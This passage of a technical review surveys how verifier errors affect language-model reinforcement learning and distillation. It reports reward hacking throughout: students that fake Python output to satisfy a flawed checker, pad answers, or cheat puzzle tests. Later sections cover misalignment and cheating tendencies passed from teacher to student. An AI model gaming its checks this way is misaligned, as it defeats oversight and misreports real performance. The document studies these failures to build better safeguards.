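Egashira, Vero and colleagues distinguish random verifier errors from systematic ones in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct, while the chance of a systematic error also depends on the particular problem or response. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific flaws into an otherwise perfect verifier. The accuracies below are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which scored 20.6% before training, measured at the sampling temperature used in training.

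| Flaw in the verifier | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

The last two flaws look alike but had very different effects. Under the first, the student mostly put "Certainly" in front of ordinary, correct arithmetic. Once nearly every response passed, training no longer pushed it to improve. Under the second, the student wrote Python code and then made up the code's output. One such response gave about −33.05 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

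Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by conditional advantage, their term for the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. If those responses are worse than average and already common, rewarding them leads to collapse. If they are better than average, accuracy levels off early. If they are worse than average but rare, the trigger tends to die out before the student can exploit it. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" during training was unharmed by the flaw triggered by that word.

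The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right value, it accepted fewer wrong answers than when it allowed them on both sides, but training went worse. The effects of random errors weren't always mild. A second model, OLMo3-7B, fell from 93.5% to 80.0% when the verifier rejected a random half of its correct answers.

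Plesner and colleagues' experiment with model judges may show the same effect without planted flaws. The student's score peaked at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. The score reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. Each result comes from one run, and the two judges differ in more than their tendency to accept wrong code.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the true reward exactly while training a student on a flawed one. The student had to name the features that decided whether an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Because the policy has only 124,416 possible inputs, a program could work out the correct features in every case. One flawed verifier checked that the named features were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize extra ones. The student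 learned to add unnecessary features, in one case naming eight when only three mattered. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised true quality to an average of 0.871.

Verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them, for the same amount of ranking error. Overrating also did more damage in a replication, where the ratio was 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The size of the damage did not replicate. Damage from the verifier that ignored padding was 0.218 in the original runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten replication runs.

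Other flaws did no harm. A verifier using an outdated policy that lacked one rule scored explanations far too low by the end of training, yet students trained with it did as well as those trained on the exact reward. The verifier still ranked the explanations nearly correctly, and GRPO relies almost entirely on that ranking. A gate with a fixed threshold would be more sensitive to this error, because scores that are uniformly too low could cause it to reject a good teacher.

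### Persistent errors that did little harm

Zhang's preregistered study, however, suggests that systematic false acceptance is not always dangerous. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with either the original tests or the much larger extended suite as the reward. The original suite's errors are persistent. On the tasks that an audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

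The leaky tests raised training reward by 8.37 points but barely affected what the student learned. On held-out problems, the student trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.75 on that gap. The comparison covers only small models and 400 training steps, so the leaky tests might do more harm in longer runs or with larger models.

The student doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. False acceptances were as common in the first steps as in the last, and their share did not grow when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. When a right program and a wrong one passed in the same group, they earned equal rewards, so training did not favor the wrong one. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extended tests.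 Only suspect code was rewarded in those groups, but such programs still did not become more common.

Differences in error type explain most of the apparent disagreement between these studies, and Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion in a survey of 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, while systematic false acceptances can cause a plateau or collapse if the student can easily produce more of whatever triggers them. The verifier errors in Zhang's study were systematic, but each depended on a particular bug in a particular task, so no single habit would have triggered many of them. The optimistic title of Plesner and colleagues' paper refers to errors redrawn at random, and they say their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

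### What carries over to a frozen teacher

TGOPD's teacher is frozen and gets no reward for its probes, so it cannot learn that "Certainly" or "python" gets accepted and start writing it more often. In Egashira and colleagues' runs with near misses, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. The probes' false acceptance rate cannot climb this way, because the teacher's chance of passing on a given problem stays the same throughout training.

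The teacher can still trigger an error by habit. If it normally writes Python to do arithmetic, it will pass every probe under the "python" flaw without having learned anything from the verifier. So the part of the "python" result that depends on adaptation does not carry over, but the false acceptance itself does. How often it happens depends on the teacher's existing style. (A teacher that trained against a similar verifier may have picked up such habits earlier.)

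Zhang's persistent errors carry over more fully, since they were present before training began. They may affect a gate more than they affected the student, because GRPO gives a wrong program no advantage over a right one when both pass, while a gate counts each false pass toward the threshold.

A frozen teacher also makes these errors easier to find in advance. Zhang's audit drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and checked the accepted ones against the extended tests. The results predicted which tasks would later reward suspect code (a rank correlation of 0.80), even though the model changed during training. A developer could audit a teacher's probes the same way, and the teacher would not change afterward.

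False acceptance at the gate also does limited harm. The gate can only withhold the teacher's scores, so when an error opens it, the student receives only what it would have received under ungated distillation. A verifier that accepted everything would turn TGOPD back into ungated distillation, erasing the one or two points that the method had gained.

The fallback has no such limit, because the student can adapt during it. The gate offers some protection against verifier errors specific to one problem. If the verifier accepts almost anything on a problem, the teacher's probes will pass and GRPO will not run there. If it rejects everything, the gate closes and GRPO runs, but all the student's rollouts fail, so their advantages are zero. Errors that the student triggers and the teacher does not are the dangerous ones. On problems where the gate is closed, GRPO would reward the trigger, as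 it did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

Teaching on the other problems might limit such a habit, since the teacher would tend to penalize text it would not write itself. In a loosely similar experiment, Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing this every second step prevented the "python" collapse, but doing it every tenth step only slowed the collapse. A teacher's scores correct errors less directly than a perfect verifier's verdicts, so I would not rely on them to prevent the habit.

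If a student might exploit the verifier, dropping the fallback and keeping the gate is probably safer. The fallback contributed anywhere from none to nearly all of the gain in TGOPD's ablations, so the loss from dropping it would vary.

Gates that check the student's own rollouts lack the protection that a frozen teacher provides, because the student's outputs change as it learns. In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' method, a wrong rollout that the verifier accepts stays in training if the teacher also scores it favorably overall. The rollouts the gate keeps therefore depend partly on the kinds of answers the student tends to produce.

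### A gate tested with flipped verdicts

In *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the verdicts that their method, success-referenced distillation, relies on. The method is meant to save teacher computation. The student writes four rollouts per problem, and the method consults the teacher only if some succeed and some fail. It then compares the student's internal states in each failed rollout with those in a successful one, and sends the teacher a single failed rollout, favoring those that drift away from the successful one and stay away, with a discount for length.

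Chen and colleagues first audited the verifier on 400 items for each of three teacher–student pairs and found error rates of 1.0% to 2.25%. They then flipped verdicts at random. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The last row is a control in which the teacher received a randomly chosen failed rollout from any problem, with the same teacher budget.

| | Qwen | Skywork | Granite |
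|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 37.17 | 41.23 | 14.98 |
| 5% flipped | 37.05 | 41.07 | 14.87 |
| 10% flipped | 36.84 | 40.83 | 14.72 |
| Random choice, no flips | 36.14 | 40.02 | 14.05 |

At a 10% flip rate, the method lost only 0.26 to 0.40 points, but that was roughly 30% of its advantage over random choice, which was about one point.

Verifier errors should cause only small losses in this design, because a wrong verdict mainly wastes part of the teacher's budget. With 10% of verdicts flipped, four failed rollouts look like a mixture of successes and failures 34% of the time, so the teacher often scores a rollout from a problem that the method should have skipped. The verdict affects only which rollout the teacher scores, so the scores are the same as in ordinary distillation.

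This is limited evidence about TGOPD because Chen and colleagues' gate checks only the student's answers and has no GRPO fallback, and the flips were random. They warn that systematic errors could bias which rollouts receive supervision. The main experiments in *Verify Before You Distill* vary the gate's threshold and fallback, but not the verifier's accuracy. A more relevant test would make the verifier accept wrong answers on a fixed set of problems, then run TGOPD with and without the fallback to show how much of the damage comes through the teacher and how much through the reward.

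## Faults shared by the teacher and its verifier

A frozen teacher may have learned to exploit the verifier before distillation began. A developer with only one automatic check for a domain will probably use it both to train the teacher with RLVR and to gate the teacher during distillation. The verifier will then be unusually bad at finding the teacher's remaining errors, because training has already removed most of those it can detect.

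Suppose a model answers 50% of its problems correctly, makes errors that the verifier rejects on 45%, and makes errors that the verifier accepts on 5%. Training rewards the correct answers and the accepted errors alike. If training removes nine tenths of the rejected errors and the other two groups grow in proportion, rejected errors fall to 4.5%, correct answers rise to about 86.8%, and accepted errors rise to about 8.7%.

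| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 86.8% |
| Wrong and rejected | 45% | 4.5% |
| Wrong and accepted | 5% | 8.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts | 10% | 66% |

The model is much better, and a pass is as reliable as before, since 91% of accepted answers are correct in both columns. But the same verifier code that used to reject nine wrong answers in ten now rejects about one in three. A developer who measured its false acceptance rate on the starting model's answers would badly underestimate the rate for the trained teacher. The example is fairly mild because it assumes that accepted errors grow no faster than correct answers, and they may grow faster if they are easier to produce.

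### Floating objects in image generation

The cleanest experiment on a shared fault used image models, not language models. In *What to Practice and What to Trust*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a teacher trained with a version of GRPO for image models to follow prompts about object counts and positions. The student was the same base model without that training. It learned by imitating the teacher's images for 1,000 prompts, so the method resembles filtered imitation more than on-policy distillation.

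The verifier finds each object, draws a box around it and compares the centers of the boxes. For "a cup on top of a table", it checks only that the cup is higher than the table, so it accepts a cup floating in mid-air. The teacher was trained to satisfy the same kind of rule. On 200 prompts about physical contact, the base model scored 94.0 out of 100 and the teacher scored 77.3. The two models differ only in that training, so it probably caused the drop.

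Verification still helped overall. On 1,400 held-out prompts about positions and counts, a student that imitated the teacher's first image for each prompt scored 84.8. A student that imitated the first image the verifier accepted scored 90.5, which is 5.7 points higher and above the teacher's own 85.4. The gain appeared in all eight training runs. But on the contact prompts, the same filter had no consistent effect, lowering the score by 1.2 points with one set of training prompts and raising it by 1.4 with another.

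The researchers then replaced 119 of the training prompts with "on top of" prompts. They varied the model that drew the images for these prompts and the verifier that selected the images. A second verifier ignored the boxes' positions. It selected an image only if the detector found both objects and if a vision-language model confirmed that one rested on the other. The table gives the students' contact scores.

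| Source of the "on top of" images | Position check | Contact check |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.2 | 89.9 |
| Base model | 95.3 | 95.1 |

The contact check recovered 5.7 points when the images came from the teacher and none when they came from the base model. The position check therefore did harm only when it filtered images from a teacher with the same blind spot. The base-model control also makes it unlikely that the scoring model simply preferred students trained on images chosen by another vision-language model.

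The second check removed only about half of the harm. Both sets of images in the right-hand column passed the contact check, and the other 881 training examples were identical, yet students scored about 5 points higher on contact when trained on the base model's images than on the teacher's. The teacher's approved images may have had a fault that the second check missed, such as objects that barely touched.

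The vision-language model judged that 40 of the 119 teacher images that passed the position check showed floating objects. To measure the effect of the number of floating images, the researchers started with the contact-checked images and swapped in floating ones.

| Floating images added | Share of all training images | Contact score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 89.9 |
| 33 | 3.3% | 84.1 |
| 65 | 6.5% | 81.8 |
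| 98 | 9.8% | 76.1 |

At the highest dose, contact accuracy fell by 13.8 points, but the score on the 1,400 position and counting prompts changed by about one point, so a developer watching only that broader score would have seen almost nothing wrong. The highest dose was deliberate, and the 5.7-point loss is a better estimate of the accuracy lost through ordinary filtering with this verifier.

The position check did no harm when the teacher did not share the verifier's fault. Qwen-Image, a model from another family, scored 99.0 on contact. Its students scored 96.7 when trained on position-checked images and 95.3 when trained on unchecked ones. The verifier would still have accepted a floating cup, but this teacher rarely drew one.

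These contact results come from three training runs per condition, and no person rated the images. But the contact check helped in every run with the teacher's images. The gain was a similar 5.2 points when measured with a second scoring model, and a student with a different architecture gained 7.3 points.

A language-model gate would probably pass on such faults less efficiently. The image student copied the flawed images directly, whereas the errors that Li, Jiang and colleagues planted spread slowly under reverse KL unless the student already made them occasionally. But a teacher that shared a fault with its verifier would pass the probes as easily as these images passed the filter.

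### Cheating that passed the filter

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar leak in language models. The models had to solve puzzles by combining a set of numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). The training reward, called the proxy reward, came from a test program that a model could pass without solving the puzzle. The researchers also checked each answer against the original puzzle to obtain a true reward, which they withheld from the main training runs.

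OpenAI's o4-mini, the teacher, wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, the teacher had cheated, typically after failing to find a real solution. The test's precision was 98.8%, but it passed roughly a third of the teacher's failures, since it rejected only about 400 responses and accepted nearly 190 cheats. A gate that used this test could therefore open on problems the teacher had failed to solve.

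The students were eight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When GRPO trained them directly on the proxy reward, two learned to cheat (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B). The researchers then had the other six imitate the filtered solutions before GRPO. Results for five of them were:

| Student | Cheating after imitation and GRPO |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | over 96% |
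| Qwen3-8B | over 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | under 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | near zero |

The students almost never cheated right after imitation, so testing them at that point would have missed the problem. GRPO then amplified the habit because its reward came from the same flawed test. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student cheated, it almost always used a method the teacher had demonstrated. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which had learned without demonstrations, cheated in a different way. This suggests that the student picked up its method from the teacher, although the two models also differ in size.

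Students with low rates in the table may still be vulnerable. In a separate experiment with 2,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% when at least 5% of the examples contained cheating. Cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, a monitoring model classified 38% of the Qwen2.5-7B student's passing solutions as cheating after training, up from 3% before.

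Removing the cheating solutions before imitation kept cheating near zero in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though GRPO still used the flawed test. The true reward rose to about 0.78, the highest of any remedy Khalifa and colleagues tried. Without this filtering, a student that cheats 96% of the time solves at most 4% of the puzzles. A strict instruction not to cheat also suppressed cheating, but it reduced the true reward to zero.

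The successful filter only had to run once, before training, but it needed a reliable way to tell real solutions from false ones. Telling them apart is easy for arithmetic puzzles and much harder for most programming tasks. The filter also would not have helped the two students that discovered cheating on their own.

### Traits carried by correct answers

In both experiments so far, a better check of the teacher's output could find the fault. But a teacher can also pass on an unwanted trait through output that contains no fault, an effect that Cloud and co-authors described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them developed the same preference. Misaligned teachers, which tended to give harmful or untruthful responses, also passed on that tendency through numbers, code and written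 reasoning.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether this happens when the teacher only scores the student's text. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and used the resulting model as the teacher. The student started as the original model and trained on harmless prompts. The table gives the share of the student's medical and sports answers that were coherent but misaligned. That share was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

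| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's responses | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on its own responses | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On general prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than imitation did, even though the student never trained on the teacher's text. Training on mathematics problems passed on much less, despite using about six times as many examples, but it still raised the misalignment rate from 6.7% to several times that.

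In the experiment closest to verifier-gated teaching, the student matched the teacher's probabilities on reference solutions to the mathematics problems and ended with a misalignment rate of 21.8%. An answer checker would have approved all of these solutions, because the misalignment was in the teacher's probabilities. Probes might not have helped either, since a teacher fine-tuned to give bad medical advice may still be able to solve mathematics problems.

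Screening the student's own text didn't help. With a different student, Askin and colleagues had a model judge remove misaligned rollouts before each update, discarding 15% to 20% of all rollouts. After three passes through the data, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the screen. So the transfer cannot depend only on the teacher rewarding the occasional bad answer that the student writes.

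The usual explanation is that the two models start from the same weights. Cloud and co-authors proved that, under suitable conditions, a small update toward the teacher's outputs also moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher's other behavior. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) illustrates this with a small experiment on handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognize digits, while the student starts from the same weights and learns only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

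The student then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, although it had never trained on one. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed toward better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about the same as guessing, but the student matched the three outputs just as well as before. The removed part was tiny, since the average cosine similarity between the updates and that direction was only 0.008, but it added up over many updates.

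A student trained on a teacher's text can pick up far more of the teacher's traits when both start from the same model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on those sequences, a student that started from the same Qwen model named cats as its favorite in 57% to 80% of answers, compared with a few percent for a Llama student.

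A shared base model may matter less in on-policy distillation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Most were small models without instruction training, and the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, including the word "bear" itself. In a related test with a smaller teacher and a larger student, removing animal names from the loss left almost no transfer.

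TGOPD's teachers and self-distillation teachers both start from the same model as the student, and the evidence that hidden traits transfer from teacher to student is strongest in that case. A developer who switches to an unrelated teacher to avoid hidden traits may get worse scores, because the student's text will be less familiar to the new teacher.

The traits can include a tendency to cheat. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), by Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game wrote number sequences, and students from the same base model were trained on the probabilities the teacher gave those numbers. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of control teachers. Removing examples of cheating from the training data cannot prevent this, because the number sequences contain none.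 Removing them worked in *Countdown-Code*, perhaps partly because o4-mini and its Qwen student came from different model families.

### What a second verifier can catch

A second verifier is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first and the teacher has never trained against it. In the earlier illustration, the original verifier accepts 66% of the trained teacher's wrong answers. If a second verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, independently of the first, both accept only about 7%. If it instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers that the first one accepts, both accept about 53%.

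Requiring probes to pass a second verifier also increases false rejections. If each verifier independently rejects 10% of correct answers, a probe from a perfect teacher passes both 81% of the time. The two-of-three gate would then open for that teacher on 91% of problems, down from 97% with one verifier.

Different programs can still make the same mistakes. Two answer checkers that use the same faulty key will accept the same wrong answer, and two test suites written from the same incomplete description may leave out the same requirement. The contact check worked because it measured contact, which the position check did not. Someone first had to notice that contact mattered. The researchers did not test that verifier on other kinds of prompts.

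If the second verifier is a model judge, it should probably come from a different family than the teacher. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 21 models as both solvers and verifiers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. For strong reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek, verification helped most when the solver and verifier came from different families, and very little when a model checked its own work.

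A judge can also pass on its own traits if its scores become the student's reward. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a favorite animal and had it score lists of numbers or invented words written by a student from the same base model. Training the student on those scores with GRPO moved it toward that animal in 17 of 46 valid experiments, at a 5% false-discovery rate. The effects were tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by several percent, and the researchers detected none with judges from another model family.

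More answer checks would not stop the misalignment that Askin and colleagues transferred through reference solutions, because those solutions were correct. They would also miss anything else that answer checks don't examine, such as the quality of the teacher's scores on the student's text. To find an inherited trait, a developer has to test the trained student on the kind of prompt where the trait would appear, such as medical questions after training on mathematics, and that requires some idea of what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method for discovering and preventing transfer without knowing the trait in advance.

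A second verifier also loses its value if the developer uses it as a training reward, because the next teacher will then learn the errors it accepts. It would be safer to use the second verifier only to check a frozen teacher's probes, and to take the GRPO rewards from the first. The student could still learn to exploit the first verifier, but it would get no reward for exploiting the second, so the developer could also use the second to test the finished student.

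## Gates for tasks without an answer key

Many questions have no answer key or tests, so developers have tried to judge correctness from other signals, such as whether a model's answers agree with one another.

| Substitute for a key | What it controlled | Where students improved |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among a teacher's answers | Which teacher solutions the student learned from | Mathematics questions written from documents |
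| Majority vote of the student's answers | The student's reward | Competition mathematics, in short runs or on small problem sets |
| Formal proof of the majority answer | The student's reward | Mathematics problems that a program can translate into Lean |
| True answers for a selected 20% of problems | The student's reward | Reasoning problems |
| The model's own checks | Which of its own solutions it copied, or its reward | Mathematics, science, programming and number puzzles |
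| A judge with a list of criteria | Which expert could teach, or the student's reward | Science and medical questions |

In these studies, only agreement and criteria-based judging have gated a teacher. Any estimate of how well the other substitutes would work as gates is inferred from their use in rewards and data filters.

### Agreement among a teacher's answers

Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026), in *GATES*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer mathematics questions without the documents on which the questions were based. The privileged teacher, which they call the tutor, was the same model with the document in its prompt. Training on each question had three steps:

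1. The teacher writes eight solutions.
2. If at least four reach the same final answer, the gate opens. Otherwise training skips the question.
3. The student learns to reproduce the solutions that reach the agreed answer, except any that mention the document.

The teacher also scores the student's own rollouts, but this part of the loss has only a tenth of the weight. The method is therefore mostly imitation, filtered by agreement instead of an answer key.

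With the gate, accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 46.0% to 62.0%. Without it, accuracy reached 54.0%, or four fewer correct answers. On four public benchmarks, where the student's final answer was the most common of eight samples, the gated student averaged 35.4% and the ungated one 31.1%. The advantage disappeared when each student gave only its single most probable answer, with the gated student scoring 40.0% and one that had copied all the teacher's solutions scoring 40.3%. Both did worse with voting, which is odd because voting normally helps.

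The ablation also provides little evidence about questions on which the teacher gives no consistent answer. All 551 training questions had already passed a stricter test, in which at least five of eight teacher answers agreed, so removing the gate mainly let in solutions that disagreed with the majority. The reference answers for the held-out questions were the majority answers of a larger model.

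Stein and colleagues do not report how often the agreed answers were wrong. The closest figure is the teacher's 70.1% accuracy on the training questions. When the agreed answer to a question is wrong, at most three of the eight answers can be right, so with that average accuracy, anywhere from none to nearly half of the agreed answers could be wrong.

### Consistent mistakes

Suppose a car drives to a town at 30 miles an hour and returns at 60. Its average speed is 40, because it spends longer on the slow leg, but the tempting answer is 45. If a teacher has an 80% chance of answering 45 on each attempt, there is a 99% chance that at least four of eight attempts will give that answer. With an answer key, TGOPD's two-of-three gate would open only about 10% of the time, even if all the teacher's other answers were right.

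A consensus gate can also reject a better teacher. A teacher that gives the right answer 40% of the time, and a different wrong answer each time it fails, gets four matching answers out of eight only 41% of the time. Taking more samples makes this worse. With 80 answers and the same requirement that half agree, the better teacher would pass about 4% of the time, while the worse one would almost always pass.

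Even when the teacher can read a document, all eight answers can agree and be wrong if the document contains a misprint or the teacher misreads a passage the same way every time.

This may have mattered when Stein and colleagues had the model write its own training questions. The benchmark average was 29.8%, versus 35.4% with questions written by a larger model. Adding a reward for correct teacher answers raised the best result to 38.3%. The researchers suggest that this reward corrects cases where solutions confidently agree on a wrong answer. But they define the correct answer as the one most of the teacher's solutions reached, so the reward would reinforce the same mistakes.

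### Majority votes as rewards

If the student's reward depends on agreement, the student can increase its reward by becoming more consistent, even if it doesn't become more accurate. In majority-vote training, the student generates a group of rollouts, the most common answer becomes the label, and every rollout that matches it gets a reward of 1.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it did as well as a model trained on true answers. Later the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, as did reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match what a true key would have given. The paper plots the decline in reward accuracy, which Gupta and Joshi describe as a drop from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps in one run. The most stable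 settings only delayed the collapse to around step 1,000.

Rewards can be accurate early in training even when most labels are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start but 92% of the rewards were. If three of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer and the other five give five different wrong answers, the shared answer becomes the label and the other five correctly receive no reward. As training makes the student more consistent, more rollouts match the wrong label and are wrongly rewarded.

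He and colleagues also derive how quickly this can happen. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current student. One round of training can raise $p$ to at most

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

which multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If this factor were 2 and each round achieved the maximum, a wrong majority answer that began at 40% would reach 57% after one round and over 95% after five. A correct answer that began at 30% would fall to about 2%.

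Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems avoided the collapse, while training on 512 or more did not. He et al. attribute this stability to small sets moving the student less far from its starting point. They also trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong. Accuracy on other competition problems still improved, even though the student had not learned the right answers to the training problems.

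The method may therefore suit a model that has to adapt to one small, fixed set of problems. After majority-vote training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single answers to those problems averaged 68.1% accuracy. Before that training, a majority vote over 1,024 of the model's samples scored 50.8%. The gain may be inflated. Gupta and Joshi warn that this model's earlier training data probably included problems from that competition.

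GATES could have a similar feedback loop, because its teacher and student share weights and training changes both. One pass over 551 questions, at 32 per step, is about 17 updates, too few to show whether the method would eventually collapse. Freezing the teacher would remove the loop, but the teacher's consistent mistakes would still pass the gate.

### Adding a little outside checking

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the majority vote but rewards the majority answer only if it is proved. After the student writes eight rollouts, an automatic pipeline translates the problem and the majority answer into Lean and looks for a proof. If it finds one, the rollouts with that answer get a reward of 1. If it doesn't, those rollouts get a small penalty, and each of the other rollouts gets a reward based on how many of them share its answer. Each problem needs only one call to the proof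 pipeline. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks after training on 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Student | Majority vote | With proof check | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.64 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.92 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.42 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

The proof check worked nearly as well as true answers for all three students. Its advantage over majority voting is harder to estimate because of a control run in which students earned the reward for matching the majority answer even when the pipeline found no proof. By the paper's formula, this is the same reward as plain majority voting, yet the smallest student scored 28.26, compared with 32.64 under majority voting, and the largest scored 34.16, compared with 41.42. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to reinforcing unproved answers, but plain majority voting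 reinforces them too. The gap more likely comes from variation between runs that collapse at different times, or from some other difference in setup.

The check's precision on the training problems was 84.5%, so about one accepted answer in six was wrong, and its recall was 88.0%. A model judge had lower precision, at 75.9%, but higher recall, at 96.1%. Most of the pipeline's errors probably come from translation into Lean. A developer could put a teacher's agreed answer through the same pipeline, which would reject the wrong average speed of 45 if the translation was faithful.

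Wang, Lu and colleagues (*When Self-Belief Misleads*, 2026) instead obtain true answers for a few selected problems and use majority labels for the rest. According to Gupta and Joshi, true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose the problems, but not when they were chosen at random.

A true answer changes training only where the majority answer is wrong. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. On MATH-500, supplying true answers for a random fifth of the problems would leave about 21% of the labels wrong, while supplying them only where the majority was wrong would leave about 6%. No method can choose that well, because it has to pick the problems before it sees their true answers.

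Even a poor verifier can help if its verdicts only adjust the weights in a majority vote. The tool-based verifier in the same study had a precision of 25% to 39%, yet giving extra weight to the answers it accepted beat plain majority-vote training in all 15 comparisons. Discarding the answers it rejected did harm. A strict gate is more like discarding than reweighting, so it probably needs a more accurate verifier.

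### Models that check their own solutions

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) uses no answer key, outside teacher or tools. A Qwen3 model writes eight solutions to each question, then checks each solution in three ways. It guesses the question from the solution and compares its guess with the original, looks for factual and logical errors, and judges whether the solution is complete and correct. It repeats each check five times, and a solution passes only if all 15 verdicts are favorable. The model then trains on the first passing solution to each question.

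The table gives the change in average accuracy on two held-out benchmarks per subject for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| | All solutions | Self-verified solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.4 | +8.4 |
| Science | +3.3 | +5.6 |
| Programming | −1.6 | +4.2 |

The paper's abstract gives 16.7 points for mathematics, but that figure is the sum of the gains on two benchmarks. A single prompt asking whether the solution was correct, also repeated five times, gained 4.9 points in mathematics, so the three-part check seems to matter. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the results vary erratically between settings. Repeating each check three times instead of five cut the mathematics gain to about 4 points, and training on one lightly filtered programming set left the model worse than before.

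Requiring 15 favorable verdicts discards many good solutions. If each verdict independently had a 5% chance of rejecting a correct solution, only 46% of correct solutions would pass. Writing eight solutions per question makes up for some of this loss. Lee and Liang also warn that training on a model's own solutions could reinforce its systematic mistakes.

A model's own checks should work best where checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. To check an answer, the model only had to confirm that its expression used the right numbers and reached the target. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200, then recovered, and the true reward kept rising. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

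An outside verifier does not always choose better training examples than the model. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24 of its own plans for rearranging stacks of blocks. In the first comparison, the model solved 102 of 160 new problems when an outside program had chosen the plans and 69 when the model had chosen them. Eight further pairs of training runs showed no reliable advantage (p = 0.37), and one pair clearly favored the model's choices. However, 13 of the 24 training problems had only one candidate plan, which was valid, so more than half of the training examples were the same whether the program or the model chose them.

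### Judges with lists of criteria

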